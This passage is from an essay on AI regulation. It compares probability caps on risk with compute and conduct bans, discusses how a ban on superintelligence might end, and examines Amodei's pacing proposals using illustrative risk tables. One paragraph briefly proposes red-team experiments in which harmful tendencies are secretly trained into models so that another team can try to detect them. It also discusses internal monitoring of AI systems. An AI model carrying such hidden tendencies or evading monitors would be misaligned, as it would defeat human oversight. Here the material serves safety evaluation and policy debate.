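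They want rule-makers to consider the estimate when setting the capability threshold, but not to be bound by it. A rule-maker might keep a threshold that looks too lax given the estimate because the risk model seems unreliable or the capability has large benefits. They would also let a high estimate trigger a milder duty, such as notifying the regulator or running more tests. A mistaken estimate would then delay a developer but would not determine whether it could release its model.

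Touzet and colleagues reach a related conclusion after surveying nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. Each field combines fixed guarantees against the worst events with a probabilistic assessment of the remaining risks. A fixed guarantee shows that a system meets a precise criterion in a specified situation, however likely that situation is. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a set tolerance before certifying a system for use. This proposal is closer to a probability cap than what Koessler and colleagues recommend, and it would face the same auditing problems as a cap.

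Fixed guarantees are difficult because nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. Until such systems exist, it is easier to guarantee things about a model's surroundings, such as how fast data can leave the building. An inspector can check the cables without understanding the model, but slow cables do not stop harmful text from getting out, because text needs very little capacity.

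### From a tolerated risk to a limit on training

Suppose a government will tolerate an added probability of 1 in 10,000 per year that a company's AI model enables a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The choice of period matters because, as Koessler and colleagues note, a 12-month limit would suit the business year but could leave out weapons that take several years to develop.

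Analysts estimate that some group makes a serious attempt once every 20 years, and that without AI one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. They then estimate how much a model would help, given its score on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The added risk per year is

(1/20) × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without it)

| Model's test score | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Added probability per year |
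|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 20% | 1.2 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 40% | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 60% | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 80% | 20 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The risk passes the tolerated level at a score of roughly 47 percent. The rule-maker sets the capability threshold at 40 percent to leave a margin and forbids releasing any model above that score without specified safeguards.

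Nobody can test a model before training it, so the rule-maker adds a compute threshold. If no model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has scored 40 percent, the law might require permission for any run above 10^24. That leaves a tenfold margin for improvements in training methods, which could use it up in about one to two years.

| Step | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | 1 in 10,000 per year | Political judgement |
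| Frequency of attempts | Once in 20 years | A few past cases, intelligence reports and expert judgement |
| Help from AI | Success twice as likely at a score of 40% | Trials with volunteers, and judgement about real attackers |
| Capability threshold | 40% instead of 47% | Judgement about how wrong the risk model could be |
| Compute threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Records of past models, and judgement about future methods |
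| Compliance | Whether an unapproved run passed 10^24 FLOP | Chips, logs and power records |

Every row except the last involves judgement. If attempts happened once every five years, a model scoring 40 percent would add 1 in 5,000 to the risk, twice the tolerated amount, so the capability threshold would have to fall to between 20 and 40 percent. The compute threshold would probably fall too, but the inspector's work would stay the same.

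The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP without deriving it from a risk model. They claim that a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and report that many experts put the chance at around that level. They admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a particularly dangerous model. Because a limit set too high could be disastrous, they choose a low one and allow governments to change it later.

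This is less precise than the biological example, but the estimate also doesn't need to be as accurate. Someone who would tolerate a chance of 1 in 10,000 has the same reason to act whether the true chance is 1 percent or 25 percent. Accuracy matters only if the true chance might be near the tolerated level. The argument is weak where it moves from "too dangerous" to a particular number of operations. A critic could change that number by a factor of 100 without contradicting any evidence that Scher and colleagues offer.

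### Whether a ban only moves the argument

A supporter of probability caps could object that using risk estimates to write rules only moves the dispute from enforcement to lawmaking. The two assessors who disagreed about the imaginary company's safeguards would disagree just as much in front of a parliamentary committee. If the committee believed the wrong one, the law would be too strict or too lax for every company.

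A ban still requires a risk estimate, as the objection says, but it changes how often people have to argue about the estimate and who supplies it. Under a cap, they have to argue about it for each new model, and the developer that wants to release the model usually produces the figures. When writing a ban, a legislature can hear from developers, their critics and independent specialists in public, before anyone knows which company's product the limit will stop. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about companies, which have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. They add that developers would still have some reason to produce low estimates for setting capability thresholds, though the effect on any one decision would be less obvious.

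A single decision also changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose developers submit 20 dangerous models over several years, and auditors have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

A legislature might instead have a 10 percent chance of setting its limit too high, in which case all 20 models get through. Otherwise, none does. The average number of mistakes is two under both systems. For ordinary harms the two would be about equally safe, but if one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the single decision is much safer. This comparison assumes that the legislature is as accurate as the auditors, which is doubtful because auditors can examine the actual model.

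*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, argues for observable limits on similar grounds. It criticises rules that require a company to convince outside auditors that each model is safe. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements and might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover would still use risk assessment to decide how fast AI should advance, but the law would then set a limit on computing power for AI research or a six-month delay before companies can use new models in that research.

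Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit the share of computing power that companies use to improve AI follows the same pattern. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. A critic who thinks the delay would be three months can argue for a lower cap. Once the cap is law, an auditor only has to check what share of its computing power a company uses to improve AI.

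The limit will have to be debated repeatedly, because better training methods make any fixed limit less effective. A legislature could review it every year on a set date and keep the existing limit in force until the review ends. Exemptions are a greater threat, because if a company can exceed the limit by showing that its own model is safe, every application reopens the dispute over the probability of catastrophe.

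### How a ban would end

A ban that lasts until AI is safe also needs someone to decide when it is safe. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, would lift its prohibition only if the public strongly supported doing so and scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably". It doesn't define either condition or name anyone to certify that they have been met.

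The scientific condition is harder to meet than it may appear, because "will be done safely" is a prediction about what developers will do. A method that works when used carefully would not be enough. Agreement among most experts also does not guarantee a low risk. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and the other ten put it at 1 in 10. Most people would call 90 percent a broad consensus, but the average estimate is about 1 in 100. A government would have to decide whether the ten dissenters were mistaken or had noticed something the others missed.

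Experiments could supply some of the evidence. One team might secretly train harmful tendencies into a set of models while another team tried to find them. A government could also raise the compute threshold tenfold at a time, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in three steps, and require developers to predict how each new model would behave before they trained it. A failed prediction would stop the process. An inspector could verify all of these results, but the experiments would only involve systems weaker than superintelligence. Experts would still have to judge whether the methods would work on a system more capable than the people testing it.

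Any group chosen to certify the consensus would have its own interests. Many of the best-informed specialists work for AI companies and would profit if the ban ended, but excluding them would remove much of the available expertise. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement controlled by a council that begins with the United States and China, and they expect the halt could last decades. A council of rival states might lift the ban because one of them expected to win the race that followed, or keep it because one expected to lose.

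Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64 percent of people agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. This polling measured support for the ban, but the Statement requires support for ending it. A referendum or legislative vote would give a clear result if the law specified the question, the majority needed and the countries that had to vote.

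Some people fear that a ban would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rapid AI progress depends on investors' confidence, which a pause would probably destroy, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long halt unlikely, because people would not forget a technology with such large benefits. Grace also thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little. A collapse in investment could make the restart slow, but if chips kept improving, resuming would get cheaper every year. wolajacy's argument is therefore better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent one.

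The law's default may matter more than either prediction. If a ban expires after five years unless governments renew it, its supporters must prove that the danger remains, and the ban will probably end if experts are divided. A ban that continues until governments lift it will probably stay in force under the same disagreement, because its opponents must prove that the danger has passed.

### What Amodei's proposals would require

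Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a pause but supports "pacing". Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has turned that word into a definite rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would do so. It asserts that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small" but gives no number. The table separates what someone could observe under each proposal from what would still need judgement.

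| Proposal | What someone can observe | What someone must estimate or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training or internal use of a new frontier model | Whether the company completed one | Whether its conclusions are right |
| Compulsory outside testing | The tests and their results | What the results imply about real use |
| Evaluators inside the company, with access similar to employees' | Whether safety controls operate as described | Whether those controls are adequate |
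| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones | When training finished, and which model did which research job | Whether the model is significantly more capable, and whether a job improves capabilities |
| Government power to block training, internal use or release | Whether the company stopped | Whether the risk to the public is unacceptable |

The waiting period is the rule most like an ordinary conduct ban. An inspector would need the date training finished and complete logs of the company's research. The wording leaves a gap, since a developer could release ten small improvements and say that none was significant. The law could close this gap by starting a new wait whenever the model's weights changed, although this would also delay harmless corrections.

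Estimates would still determine how long the wait should be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models a wait of 60 to 90 days that begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement. This wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland wants a longer wait.

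Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. In Lifland's model, however, keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic is also delaying its next large training run by six weeks, which in the same model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. An outsider could verify either measure, so how easily a rule can be inspected is a poor guide to how much it achieves.

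Evaluators inside a company could establish that a monitoring system was switched on and that staff responded to its warnings. To decide whether the system was good enough, they would need to estimate how likely it was to fail, the question that divided the two assessors. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared such evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) objects in his response, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposal partly answers this objection by making access a legal duty, but evaluators would still need a regulator willing to act on what they found.

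The power to block depends most heavily on a contested estimate. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process can ensure that officials hear both sides and give reasons, but it can't supply the missing evidence. Lifland expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

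Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but says that liability is not enough on its own. Liability would give a company some reason to avoid dangerous conduct that the rules do not forbid. A court usually considers such conduct after the harm, so it does not have to predict whether harm will happen. But liability is little use against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no court to hear the case.

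### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose a regulator with the power to block reviews 20 models, and the evidence is clear for only five.

| Evidence | Number of models | If the developer must prove safety | If the regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Inconclusive | 15 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Clearly dangerous | 2 | Blocked | Blocked |

Taking the burden of proof off developers raises the number of models allowed from 3 to 18 on the same evidence. If one of the 15 doubtful models is dangerous, putting the burden on developers blocks 14 harmless models to stop it. That is worthwhile if the dangerous model would do more than 14 times as much harm as the loss of one harmless model. A model that caused a catastrophe killing millions almost certainly would. The calculation is less clear if the delay lets a more reckless rival get ahead,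 a possibility that Westover and Amodei both take seriously.

The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30 percent chance that a model's risk exceeds the legal cap. A regulator who must show that a breach is more likely than not would lose, and so would a developer who must show compliance with 95 percent confidence. Amodei's proposal would let the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Read literally, this puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model whose compliance is in doubt would go ahead unless the law said otherwise.

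A requirement that the developer prove safety can also weaken in practice. Westover expects strong pressure to let AI development continue, and fears that auditors who found no clear evidence of danger would approve a model that nobody had shown to be safe. The company could then continue as before with an official endorsement.

A conduct ban makes it easier to put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer holds most of the evidence. If a company cannot account for what 5,000 of its chips did last month, the law can treat the gap as a breach, and an honest company can protect itself by keeping good logs. Under a risk cap, a company may be unable to prove that its annual risk is below 1 in 10,000, however careful it is.
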